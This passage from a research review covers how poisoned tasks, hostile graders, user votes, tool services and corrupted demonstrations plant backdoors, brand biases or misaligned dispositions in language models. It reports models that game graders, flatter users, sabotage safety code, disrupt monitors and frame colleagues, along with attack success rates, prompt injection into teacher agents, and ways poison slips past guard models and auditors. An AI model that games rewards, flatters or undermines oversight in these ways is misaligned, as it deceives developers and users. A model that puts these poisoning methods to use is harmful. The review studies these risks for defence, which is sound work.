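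These tests offered only two answers, so a model that guessed would score 50%. The votes about the invented animal left the model close to undecided rather than with a firm false belief. When Hillel and colleagues asked open questions, the model returned to its original answers in the standard experiments on invented animals and financial news. Even with 5,000 hostile votes out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time.

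The attack worked much better on program code, where it was also more damaging. After training that included only 200 hostile votes, the model left out a standard security check on web connections in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming requests. Its earlier training data had contained plenty of code without the check, and Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a familiar behavior more common is easier than overriding a model's knowledge.

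The training method mattered too. With DPO, the false answer appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues say these results are comparable to KTO's, but their figures do not support this.

In Hillel and colleagues' most worrying result, 100 hostile votes among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% success rate for the false news, close to the rate with far less dilution. This seems to contradict a theoretical result, cited by Yang and colleagues, that the number of comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset is proportional to its size. The two may be compatible, because the theory is about forcing a whole policy on the model, while the experiment changed one narrow belief. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary votes, being about other subjects, fail to cancel the hostile ones. In the bound above, honest ratings on unrelated subjects add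 little to ‖g†‖, however many there are. Ratings would then offer the least protection on obscure subjects, where few honest users vote.

A real service might discard repeated votes from one account or use only a sample of them. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test commercial systems' safeguards.

### How ordinary feedback made ChatGPT flatter its users

Ratings from honest users have already changed the disposition of a widely used model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This tendency appeared across many subjects, so it counts as a disposition.

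The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the votes probably increased flattery further because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The model's memory of earlier conversations also contributed in some cases. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that would separate the effects of these causes.

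OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the flattery. The model generally did well on automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. That trial could not easily have exposed the flattery, since it relied partly on the same kind of user votes that had helped cause it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong.

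This case shows that a modest change in the reward can alter a model's character while its usual test results stay good. It does not show that an attacker could bring this about. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the votes that favoured agreeable answers came from many of them. An attacker with a few accounts could not supply a comparable number, and a hundred votes on one subject would be more likely to change what the model says about that subject than its general manner.

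### How visible each attack is

The table compares what a developer would see in each case, judging by the experiments and by OpenAI's account.

| Source of the false reward | What looks normal | What could reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned tasks | Scores, answer keys, accuracy, safety tests without the trigger | The text of the tasks |
| A customer's harmful grader | Progress on the ordinary tasks | High scores for known-bad answers; ordinary safety tests of the trained model |
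| A grading model with a hidden aim | Progress on the official aim; many of the prompts | Scores that depend on an irrelevant subject; a loss of general ability |
| Raters who plant a trigger | The grader's accuracy without the trigger | Comparisons that favour harmful answers |
| One hostile user | General ability; most votes | Many similar requests and votes from one account |
| Honest users who like flattery | Automatic tests; trials with users | Expert testers' impressions; behaviour after release |

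The customer's harmful grader is the easiest attack to notice, because the trained model is harmful without any trigger. A service can detect it by running a standard safety test before letting the customer use the model. The attack succeeds if the service does not run the test, or lets customers download the weights first.

People can easily recognize a poisoned task when they read it, but in a large dataset they may never come across one. If a dataset contains 8,000 clean tasks and 200 poisoned ones, a developer who reads 100 at random has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned task. With 100,000 clean tasks, the chance falls to 18%. If a fixed number of poisoned tasks really is enough for an attack to work at any scale, spot checks by people become less useful as datasets grow, and the developer needs a program that checks every task. Such a program should catch the openly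 harmful requests used by Guo and colleagues, but it would have more trouble with a programming task that merely favours one library.

False ratings are harder to judge one at a time, because a vote often expresses a preference, which has no correct value. A developer can check a vote for a false statement against the facts, but a vote for a shorter or friendlier answer, or for one that recommends a certain product, may be sincere. Hostile votes are more likely to stand out as a group, when one account votes hundreds of times on the same unusual subject. None of these experiments tested an attacker who spread the votes over many accounts.

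A grading model with a hidden aim is probably the hardest source of false rewards to detect from its scores alone. Its scores usually fit the official aim, and no program could check the work, which is why the developer chose a model as the grader. Comparison with an independent grader could reveal a consistent difference on some subject, but graders without hidden aims also disagree, and the developer would not know which subject to examine.

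## Tools and services that answer the agent during training

An agent in training may call a search engine, a database or another AI model several times in one episode. The company that runs such a service may have no control over the tasks or the scores, only over what the service returns. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether this is enough to shape the agent. In that study, the service formed a habit in the model by giving correct answers.

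### How correct answers form a habit

In the experiment, the model learned by imitation before any reinforcement learning. The attacker added poisoned examples to its demonstrations to teach it to call a particular outside service. The model barely learned to do this, and the attack success rate after this stage was between 0% and 0.2%. Reinforcement learning followed, with the tasks, reward function and training program all unaltered.

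The attacker can set up the service to answer every call correctly, so attempts that include a call tend to score higher than those without one. Training with an uncompromised grader then reinforces the call along with the answer. After this training, attack success on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, rose to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on held-out tests.

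The service influences training most on tasks that the model finds hard. Suppose the model calls the service in one of eight attempts and gets the right answer. If the other seven attempts fail, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65. If three of the seven succeed without the service, the advantage is only +1, and if all seven succeed, it is zero. Developers look for tasks that their model usually fails, so they unintentionally choose the ones where an outside service can have the most influence.

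For the same reason, the service has to be more accurate than the model. If the model is right 70% of the time on its own, training would discourage it from calling a service that is right 60% of the time. An attacker who has the answer key can easily meet this condition, as could a vendor that supplies both the tasks and a tool. An attacker targeting a leading laboratory with private tasks might need a stronger system than the one being trained.

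Testing the model before reinforcement learning offers little protection. A model that calls the service in 0.1% of cases has a 37% chance of making no calls in a test of 1,000 cases. Yet a training run with 8,000 tasks and eight attempts at each would start at about 64 calls per pass through the tasks, which is enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

The habit could also be hard to notice for much of the run. A rise from 0.2% to 98% multiplies the odds of a call by about 24,000, which means the odds double between 14 and 15 times. If each doubling took 20 updates (an arbitrary figure, and real training is less regular), the call rate would be only 3% after 80 updates but would pass 98% before the 300th. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure the pressures that make a trait more common during training, which might help developers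 spot such a rise while it is still small.

The lower success rate on held-out tests suggests that the habit is partly tied to the kind of task on which the model learned it. Even so, a rate of 13% in deployment would send about one task in eight to the attacker, together with whatever the agent put in its question. The attacker could also start returning false answers. According to *Trust No Tool* (2026), an agent usually cannot verify that an outside tool is trustworthy and can only infer it from repeated use. A service that was right throughout training would have an excellent record. Nor would the usual tests reveal the danger, since they check whether agents can use tools correctly and leave out what happens when the tools lie, as Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*

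### What the replies leave behind

Even if a developer discovered and blocked the service, that might not undo the attack. Zhang also found that the service's replies during training can leave the model with biases, such as a preference for certain brands, that persist in deployment even when the model makes no tool calls.

One possible explanation is that the model learns to imitate text from the attacker's service. The record of an episode contains both text the model wrote and text its tools returned. If the training loss (the quantity that determines how the weights change) covers both, each successful episode makes the service's sentences more probable as the model's own output. Developers can prevent this by masking, which leaves the tools' text out of the loss. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, masks tool outputs so that the model learns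 what to do next and when to refuse, not to imitate the tools' replies.

Masked replies can still influence the model because it reads them before it writes. Suppose the service answers a programming question correctly and adds that a certain company's library is the best choice. The model repeats the recommendation in its reasoning, uses the answer and passes the test. Because GRPO credits the whole attempt, training strengthens the recommendation along with the solution. The service keeps the two linked by recommending the brand alongside correct answers.

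The second route does not fully explain why the bias appears even when the model makes no call to the service. In training, the model wrote its recommendation after reading a reply from the service, so it might have learned only to repeat what the service returns. For the bias to appear without a call, the model would have to generalize to situations with no reply. Large networks often generalize in this way, but imitation of unmasked text would be a simpler explanation. Two training runs that differed only in masking would help to separate the explanations. Masking would be an easy remedy if it removed the bias; otherwise, developers would have to examine the content of the replies.

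Under either explanation, the service can influence what the agent learns only for a limited time. Once every attempt at a task calls the service and succeeds, all the attempts get the same score, and GRPO gets no further training signal from that task, about the brand or anything else.

How long a bias lasts is also separate from how strong it is. Models already have brand preferences, so a fair measurement needs a comparison model trained with the same correct answers but no mention of the brand. A brand that appeared in every answer would soon attract complaints. A shift in one recommendation out of a hundred would be hard to detect even with the comparison model, but it could be worth a lot to a company if the model had millions of users.

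### Alarms, false and genuine

Guard models, which classify text as harmful or harmless, did not flag the mechanism in Zhang's tests. This is unsurprising, since a request for help and a correct reply contain nothing harmful. Language models acting as auditors were also unreliable, because only 4.5% of their alarms were genuine even after repeated refinement of their instructions.

An auditor can have a precision of 4.5% because its judgement is poor or because poisoned cases are rare. If one case in 2,000 were poisoned, an auditor that caught 90% of poisoned cases and wrongly flagged only 1% of clean ones would still have a precision of about 4%. Such an auditor could still be useful. If a person could check each alarm in five minutes, finding one poisoned case would take just under two hours of work, which a large laboratory could manage. The bigger problem is that the person, like the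 auditor, may see only an agent that consulted a service and got the right answer.

Auditors can learn to raise fewer false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded a model for uncovering hidden behaviours in other models. Under their first reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. They then rewarded it for comparing well with other investigations of the same model. They also included models with nothing to hide, which proved necessary to keep false alarms low. The resulting auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It trained mostly on models given their hidden behaviour through written instructions, but its skill carried over to some fine-tuned models. An auditor could find it harder to recognize a model's calls to a helpful service as a fault.

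Counting the model's calls to each outside address is a cruder check, but it might work better against this attack. Zhang recommends monitoring the model's behaviour during and after reinforcement learning, and the count should reveal an address that goes from being called in almost no attempts to being called in most of them, though it would not reveal a brand preference.

### Getting the first call

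Zhang's attacker influenced the demonstrations and also controlled the service. Without the poisoned demonstrations, the model would have had no reason to call an unknown service, and reinforcement learning would have had no habit to strengthen. The experiment therefore does not show that an outside service can do this to a model that nobody has already tampered with.

That early foothold may not be hard to get. Zhang's *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that poisons the web text language models first learn from. Zhang trained small Qwen3 models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison, then turned them into agents without further poisoning. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's commands about 92% of the time when the trigger appeared. The attack still sometimes worked when the poison made up one part in 200,000. A service that always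 answers correctly needs a starting success rate far lower than 92%.

Clean training often fails to remove a backdoor. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), researchers planted backdoors in two small coding agents and then trained them on ordinary tasks with GRPO. The backdoor's success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% over 12 steps in the smaller agent, and from 84.1% to 83.8% over 22 steps in the larger one. The smaller agent's score on a test of command-line work rose from 24.1 to 35.6, above the original model's 31.0, so a developer checking that score would have seen only improvement.

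These backdoors stayed about equally strong during training, while calls to the service became far more frequent. This is probably because each call that brought a correct answer earned a reward, which reinforced calling, while the backdoors earned nothing on ordinary tasks and so were not reinforced.

*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that poisoned data that seems harmless alone can cause harm when mixed with clean data. In one experiment, a model trained only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as a model without that training. When 20% of the examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 16%, but only when the model received the special instructions that had accompanied the poisoned examples. The researchers suggest that because the clean examples lacked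 those instructions, the model learned to associate the bad behaviour with the instructions rather than with the task in general. A developer who tests one supplier's data on its own may therefore underestimate its effect when combined with other data.

If the developer lists a service among the agent's tools, the service might not need any earlier poisoning. The agent learns about the service from its instructions and can call it from the first episode. The training partner that Liu and colleagues studied didn't need earlier poisoning either.

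Language models readily use the tools listed for them, sometimes more than they need to. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) reports that a research agent rewarded only for its format and answers tended to overuse its tools once it had more of them. The training method in *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) addresses this by including some attempts without tools in each group, so that the agent can learn when it does not need them. On hard tasks, this would do little against a service that is always right, because the attempts without tools would score lower. Competing tools are not much of an obstacle to an attacker either, who can write a description that draws most of an already trained agent's calls to a hostile tool, as Gao (2026) showed in *A2M*.

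So agents will probably call a listed tool, but it is less clear that the supplier's replies would leave a bias. If every attempt in a group uses the same search tool and reads the same praise of a brand, the praise appears in the failures as well as the successes. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so whatever all the attempts share gets little net reinforcement. In Zhang's experiment, however, the calls were rare at first and correlated with correct answers, so any message in the replies was correlated with them too. To leave a bias, the supplier of an ordinary tool would need only some attempts to use it, or its replies to vary in a way correlated with success.

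A listed service that supplied complete solutions would also look suspicious, because developers already watch for agents that find the answers without doing the work. No published study appears to have tested whether an ordinary listed tool can bias an unpoisoned model. Such a test would match the position of most real suppliers more closely than Zhang's does.

### Corrupting the demonstrations

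A web page or tool can affect training without supplying any reward if the developer uses it to collect demonstrations. To save money, developers often have a strong "teacher" model carry out tasks, then train a cheaper "student" model to copy what it did. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can change something the teacher reads but cannot access the resulting dataset.

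The experiments used two standard tests for agents. In τ-Bench, where agents handle customer service, the attacker controlled what looked like a tool for logging compliance. Its replies contained instructions to send the customer's personal details to an outside server. In WebArena, a set of imitation websites, the code of a page contained similar instructions that a human visitor would not see. When the teacher obeyed, its mistake became part of the demonstrations. In WebArena, other models also checked whether each record made sense and discarded poor ones, but enough poisoned records got through.

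The student in both tests learned only by imitation, not by reinforcement learning, so the attack works quite differently from one in which the agent discovers that a service is useful. The table shows how each student responded to the same hidden instructions in a test, and how often it completed its ordinary tasks.

| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Poisoned demonstrations | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
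| Attack success before training | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after training | 100% | 91.65% |
| Task success before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

Boisvert and colleagues raise the objection that hidden instructions can mislead an agent even without poisoned training, an attack known as prompt injection. In the first row of attack results, the untrained students sometimes obeyed such instructions. Training on poisoned demonstrations made this failure nearly certain. Because the trigger was the injected text itself, these results do not show that a student would misbehave on seeing an innocent-looking cue.

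The rise in task success would reassure a developer, but it is a weak measure of how well the attack is hidden because it compares the poisoned student with an untrained one. The untrained model completed only 0.6% of its tasks, so almost any competent demonstrations would have improved it. A better comparison is a student trained on clean demonstrations. When the researchers put poisoned examples directly into the dataset, the students did about as well on ordinary tasks as cleanly trained ones.

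Four guard models screened the demonstrations. On WebArena, the best one flagged 69.3% of the poisoned records and no clean ones. On τ-Bench, the model that caught the most poisoned records flagged only 20.8% of them. It also flagged half of the clean records, apparently because it reacted to the addresses and card numbers that customer service involves. Two of the models flagged no poisoned records in either test. Boisvert and colleagues think the injected instructions misled these guard models as well.

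They argue that enough poison would survive screening for the attack to succeed. This is convincing for τ-Bench, where about 158 poisoned records would remain. When records were inserted directly, 100 gave a success rate of 97%, although 80 gave only 1% and 40 had no effect. The argument is weaker for WebArena, where fewer than 400 records would remain. In the direct attack, 225 records were the fewest that had any effect and 454 gave a success rate of 99%, so a filter that removed 69% of the poison might have made a considerable difference.

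Modern agents usually go through reinforcement learning after imitation. Boisvert and colleagues expect that this would not remove the backdoor and "may even reinforce" it, since the poisoned student still does its tasks well. Later results with Zhang's service and the *Kerkoporta* agents suggest that both outcomes are possible. Reinforcement learning would more likely leave the behaviour unchanged here, because sending a customer's details to a stranger earns no reward. The behaviour might become stronger if the hidden instructions also appeared during that training, because the leak would then be part of successful episodes.

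### Safety lost without an attacker

Training with tools can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when every supplier is honest. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions using a search tool. The tool searched either Wikipedia or Google, and the reward depended mainly on the answer and its format.

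The trained models refused harmful requests made in the ordinary way about as firmly as the original models did. They often ran a harmless search instead, such as looking up the legal consequences when asked how to launder money. The trained and original models differed when a short prompt made them search before they had begun to refuse. In one example, the original Qwen model made a single safe search and stopped, while the trained one made three harmful searches, each for a different step of the crime.

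The safety score for search queries fell by up to 68.6% in Qwen models and 69.6% in Llama models. The paper's summary gives both falls relative to the original models, but the results section seems to measure the 69.6% fall relative to the same trained model without the prompt. If so, the prompt accounts for part of that fall. The original models' searches were not very safe either, with the two main models averaging 36.1 and 27.6 out of 100 in one test. Training made searches less safe in both model families, at every size, and with both PPO and GRPO. Each combination had only one training run, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

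Yang and colleagues masked the retrieved text, so the models did not pick up the behaviour by copying search results. The researchers trace the behaviour to the reward, which favours direct queries because a query that closely matches the question is more likely to find the answer. The model then applies the same habit to harmful questions. GRPO weakened safety more than PPO did, which they attribute to GRPO giving every token equal credit. The experiment shows that training with masked tool outputs can still change behaviour that nobody is grading. It does not show that a message in the outputs can get past a mask, because the change came through the model's own queries.

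The researchers also found a way to prevent the damage. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished harmful queries from harmless ones, then subtracted points during training when a query resembled the harmful kind. This restored the model's original level of safety with little loss of accuracy. They tested the remedy only against the kind of prompt that had revealed the problem, so it might fail against someone trying to defeat it.

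A hostile search provider could benefit from this weakness without having caused it. If a developer finds that an agent has become less safe after training with a search tool, that alone is no reason to suspect the tool's supplier.

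## From learned actions to dispositions and goals

The search agents became less safe although nobody had rewarded them for being unsafe. Side effects of this kind could be more useful to a hostile provider than the behaviour it rewards directly. A vendor that supplies a few hundred programming tasks can influence how the agent answers medical questions or handles a customer's money only if a narrow false reward changes the agent's general dispositions.

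Suppose a coding agent has learned in a vendor's environment to pick the vendor's library. Four tests, roughly in order of difficulty, would show whether it has learned more than that one action.

| Test | What the agent would have to do |
|---|---|
| No trigger | Pick the library in ordinary work, without any special cue |
| Unlike tasks | Favour the vendor when writing a report or planning a purchase |
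| Provider gone | Keep the preference through later training to which the vendor contributes nothing |
| New means | Find another way to promote the vendor when it cannot use the library |

An agent has acquired a disposition if it favours the vendor without a cue and on tasks unlike those it trained on. The best evidence of a goal is that the agent looks for another way to get the same result when its usual action becomes impossible, because a habit would stop at that point. An agent can pass a later test while failing an earlier one. The backdoors in *Kerkoporta*, for instance, survived further training but still needed their trigger.

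### When cheating spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), from Anthropic, provides the most striking evidence that a narrow reward can change a model's character. MacDiarmid and colleagues started with a model that had no safety training. They told it about several ways to pass programming tests without solving the problem, either by describing them in its instructions or by training it on invented documents about them. They then trained it in some of Anthropic's real programming environments where those methods worked.

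The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations that the training had never included. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its answers contained reasoning about hiding malicious aims. When it worked on the code of an AI safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when practice in one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

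Adding a single line to the training instructions that presented cheating as acceptable prevented most of the spread. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this technique inoculation prompting. The tasks and the grader were unchanged, so the difference must come from how the model interpreted its own cheating. One plausible explanation is that cheating often appears alongside other misconduct in the text language models first learn from. Cheating against instructions would then make a model resemble the rule-breakers in that text, but not if the instructions permit cheating, because the model is then only following them.

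An OpenAI study comes closer to testing a hostile provider than Anthropic's faulty environments do, because its graders deliberately rewarded wrong answers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini in this way, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In experiments with GPT-4o, they found patterns of activity inside the network that corresponded to disreputable characters. The pattern they named the toxic persona had the strongest control over the misbehaviour. This fits the account of the Anthropic result, since rewarding wrong answers seems to have changed which sort of character the model imitates.

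Other researchers have seen learned exploits spread less. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes four "vulnerability games", each with a different loophole. A model could raise its score by behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test, by overstating how sure it was of its answers, by copying text that scored well on an automatic metric, or by altering an exposed score field. Models often found the loopholes without being told to look for them, and their ordinary performance sometimes improved at the same time. The exploits carried over to other situations in "structured but limited ways", which is more than memorizing a trick but well short of a change in general character.

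### A weaker effect in open models

Outsiders could not check Anthropic's result directly because its model and environments are private. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute therefore rebuilt the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). They used two sizes of Olmo 3, whose complete training history is public, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The environment was a set of programming contest problems with the same three exploits as Anthropic's study.

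When the instructions described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four models learned to cheat under most training settings. When the models could learn about the exploits only from about 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the cheating Olmo models misbehaved after training with the documents. The overall score is the average of six tests, and judging by the figures, the two tests missing from the table appear to have added nothing to it.

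| Model and run | Overall | General questions | Questions about AI alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, so it learned something beyond programming contests. But one scenario accounts for 84% of that run's overall score. A broad change of character should also have shown up in the general questions, but the rates there stayed below 4%.

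Part of the overall score also had nothing to do with cheating. When Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models in the same way but with the exploits disabled, the 7B model still became slightly more misaligned. The 32B model's score rose after training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found with its own model. In a further experiment that combined the documents with instructions describing the exploits, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat, but its misalignment score fell.

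Inoculation did not work either. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B under six versions of the instructions, ranging from a ban on cheating to a request for it. Misbehaviour in the monitor and colleague scenarios was highest under the versions meant to inoculate the model. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's finding, because the rates were low outside the colleague scenario and the experiment used a drift penalty, which later runs suggested may suppress the spread. It is still a reason not to rely on inoculation in a model where nobody has tested it.

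Golechha and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference. Three exploits may be few enough for a model to memorize without acquiring a general habit of looking for loopholes. Open models may also have a weaker sense of self for the cheating to alter. A separate test supports the idea that these models generalize less in this respect. When the researchers trained Olmo 32B on insecure code, the method that first revealed emergent misalignment in other models, the model's misalignment score rose by only about 4 percentage points.

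### What a hostile designer could add

An agent has to find an accidental loophole before it can learn to exploit it. Anthropic and the UK researchers avoided this problem by telling their models about the exploits, and a provider who writes the task descriptions could do the same with less obvious hints. The provider could also plant dozens of different loopholes. If three exploits were few enough to memorize, a larger variety might lead the agent to develop a general habit of exploiting flaws.

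The provider's control over the wording matters at least as much. Anthropic's result suggests that how far a learned behaviour spreads depends on whether the agent understands it as misconduct, and a provider of complete environments writes both the instructions and the grader. It can forbid an action in the instructions but reward it in the grader, which trains the agent to disobey. A developer who suspected this could add a line to every task permitting cheating, but that would tell the agent that cheating is acceptable even in environments where it had never considered it.

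An attacker would find it much harder to choose which traits spread. megasilverfist (2026), in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover*, reports the results of a contest to predict such side effects. A research group trained models towards or away from each of 24 tendencies and measured how all 24 changed. Contestants then tried to predict the changes. The leading entries achieved a rank correlation of about 0.3 with the real results, where perfect agreement would be 1 and the best achievable score was about 0.85. The group trained its models on demonstrations, and training with rewards may have different effects. But if those effects are similarly hard to predict, a vendor that hoped to make an agent loyal by rewarding some unrelated behaviour would mostly be guessing.

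A saboteur who only wants to damage a competitor's model might be content with an agent that lies and sabotages at random, but the developer would probably notice such broad misconduct before release. A vendor with a commercial aim instead wants an otherwise well-behaved agent with one mild preference.

### Measuring the pressure on a trait

Whether a trait spreads by accident or by design, training has to make it more probable. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition, which appeared in December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research, is a framework for measuring the training pressures responsible. Its purpose is to replace verbal arguments about why traits spread with quantities that researchers can compare, and Apollo Research tested it on several training pipelines and models. A separate framework with a similar purpose leads to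 an equation short enough to work through by hand. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, arrived at the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is the amount of the trait in a particular response, and T is the average of s over all the responses the model might give. The ratio ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before, so if ω is 1.1, the response has become 10% more likely.

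The covariance, or selection term, is positive when responses that show the trait gain probability at the expense of responses that don't. The other term, transmission, covers changes in the score of the same response. It is zero if the score depends only on the text, because an answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero when researchers measure a trait by the network's internal activity, since training may change how the network represents the trait.

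Suppose a coding agent uses a vendor's library in 20% of its attempts. Attempts with the library pass the tests 75% of the time and other attempts pass 50% of the time, so 55% pass overall. An update then makes each passing attempt 9% more likely and each failing attempt 11% less likely. The library's new share is

0.15 × 1.09 + 0.05 × 0.89 = 0.208

The grader rewarded only passing tests, but the library's share still rose from 20% to 20.8%. If both kinds of attempt had passed equally often, the share would have stayed at 20%. This update multiplies the odds of using the library by about 1.05, so 57 updates of the same strength would raise the share from 20% to 80%.

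For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the selection term simplifies to

ΔT = p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where p is the trait's present share, and ω₁ and ω₀ are the average values of ω for responses with and without it. In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.04 − 0.99), which again gives 0.008. At a share of 0.1%, the same difference in ω would raise the trait by only 0.005 percentage points. A trait that appears in every response cannot rise at all.

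Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic with GRPO. Each question came with a hint, supposedly from another person, pointing to one of the four options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints in training were right, from 10% to 90%, then measured whether changing a wrong hint changed the model's answer.

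Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Even when only 50% of the hints were right, always following them would score twice as well as guessing among four options. A provider could produce this deference just by choosing the accuracy of the hints, even with an honest grader and a correct answer key. The experiment does not show that the models became deferential in general, because the final questions were the same sort of arithmetic as in training.

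The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes, which confirms that researchers can estimate its terms from samples. The match is little evidence that the equation can forecast changes, because the equation is true by definition and ω is known only after the update. To predict how programming rewards will affect medical advice, a developer would need an ω that describes the change in medical answers, and the equation provides no way to derive that from the programming rewards. The equation is useful for monitoring a trait that someone has already thought to measure.

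A provider controls only some of these pressures. It can widen the difference between ω₁ and ω₀ by making the trait coincide with success, as Zhang's service did by giving right answers. It can raise p by wording tasks so that the trait appears more often, as Draganov and colleagues did with prompts that invited mentions of the United Kingdom. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that a reward can affect only the motives that the model expresses while it explores. But a provider of part of the training data does not control the rest, where the trait may make no difference to the score or may even lower it. It also does not control the penalty that discourages drift.

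### After the provider has gone

The evidence on whether a changed disposition survives later training is mixed. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repaired their misaligned models by training them on a few hundred good examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied ordinary safety training with chatbot-style conversations, after which their model behaved well in conversation but stayed misaligned when it worked as an agent. The two results are compatible if a repair works mainly in situations that resemble its training data. The second outcome is more dangerous for a developer because most quick tests of a model are conversations.

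In the vulnerability games, several exploits also lasted longer in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than in models that had copied them from demonstrations. Guo and colleagues likewise found that backdoors learned from rewards resisted defences better than copied ones.

A trait can also pass from the model that learned it to other models. In the vulnerability games, exploits passed from a capable teacher model to students trained on its outputs. Removing the bad examples may not prevent this transfer. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini trained only on demonstrations, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test scenario.

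Engels and Nanda compared Gemini's training data with Olmo's to find the source of the traits. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed both traits, but dropping those prompts did not. They don't know which features of the remaining data carried the traits. They conclude that a behaviour is hard to filter out but fairly easy to pass on once a teacher has it. A provider that corrupted a single influential teacher might therefore affect models that never trained in its environment.

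### Signs of a goal

An agent can appear to pursue a goal when it has only learned a habit. In one experiment, an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right because it had learned to go in that direction rather than to find the coin.

Brown and Young (2026) examined the problem on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and identified salient features as a driver of what the agents did there. A provider designs many of the features an agent sees, so it might have some influence over which goal the agent infers. However, the agents in the study were not commercial language models, and a language model has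 far more prior knowledge to draw on when it infers a goal.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, comes closest to testing whether language models will use new means to reach a learned goal. It describes programming problems whose graders have 26 different kinds of exploitable flaw. After training on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models exploited unfamiliar flaws significantly more often, whether or not they were instructed to. Memorizing the old exploits would not have enabled them to do this. But the problem descriptions contained hints about the flaws, and all the tests involved programming, so the result is better evidence of a fairly general skill or inclination than of a goal.

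If an agent acquired a goal from corrupted environments, the most likely one might be reward itself. An agent trained under hundreds of different graders could learn to work out what the current grader rewards and provide it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking and gives an example. The researchers asked an OpenAI model from late in its training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data that mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

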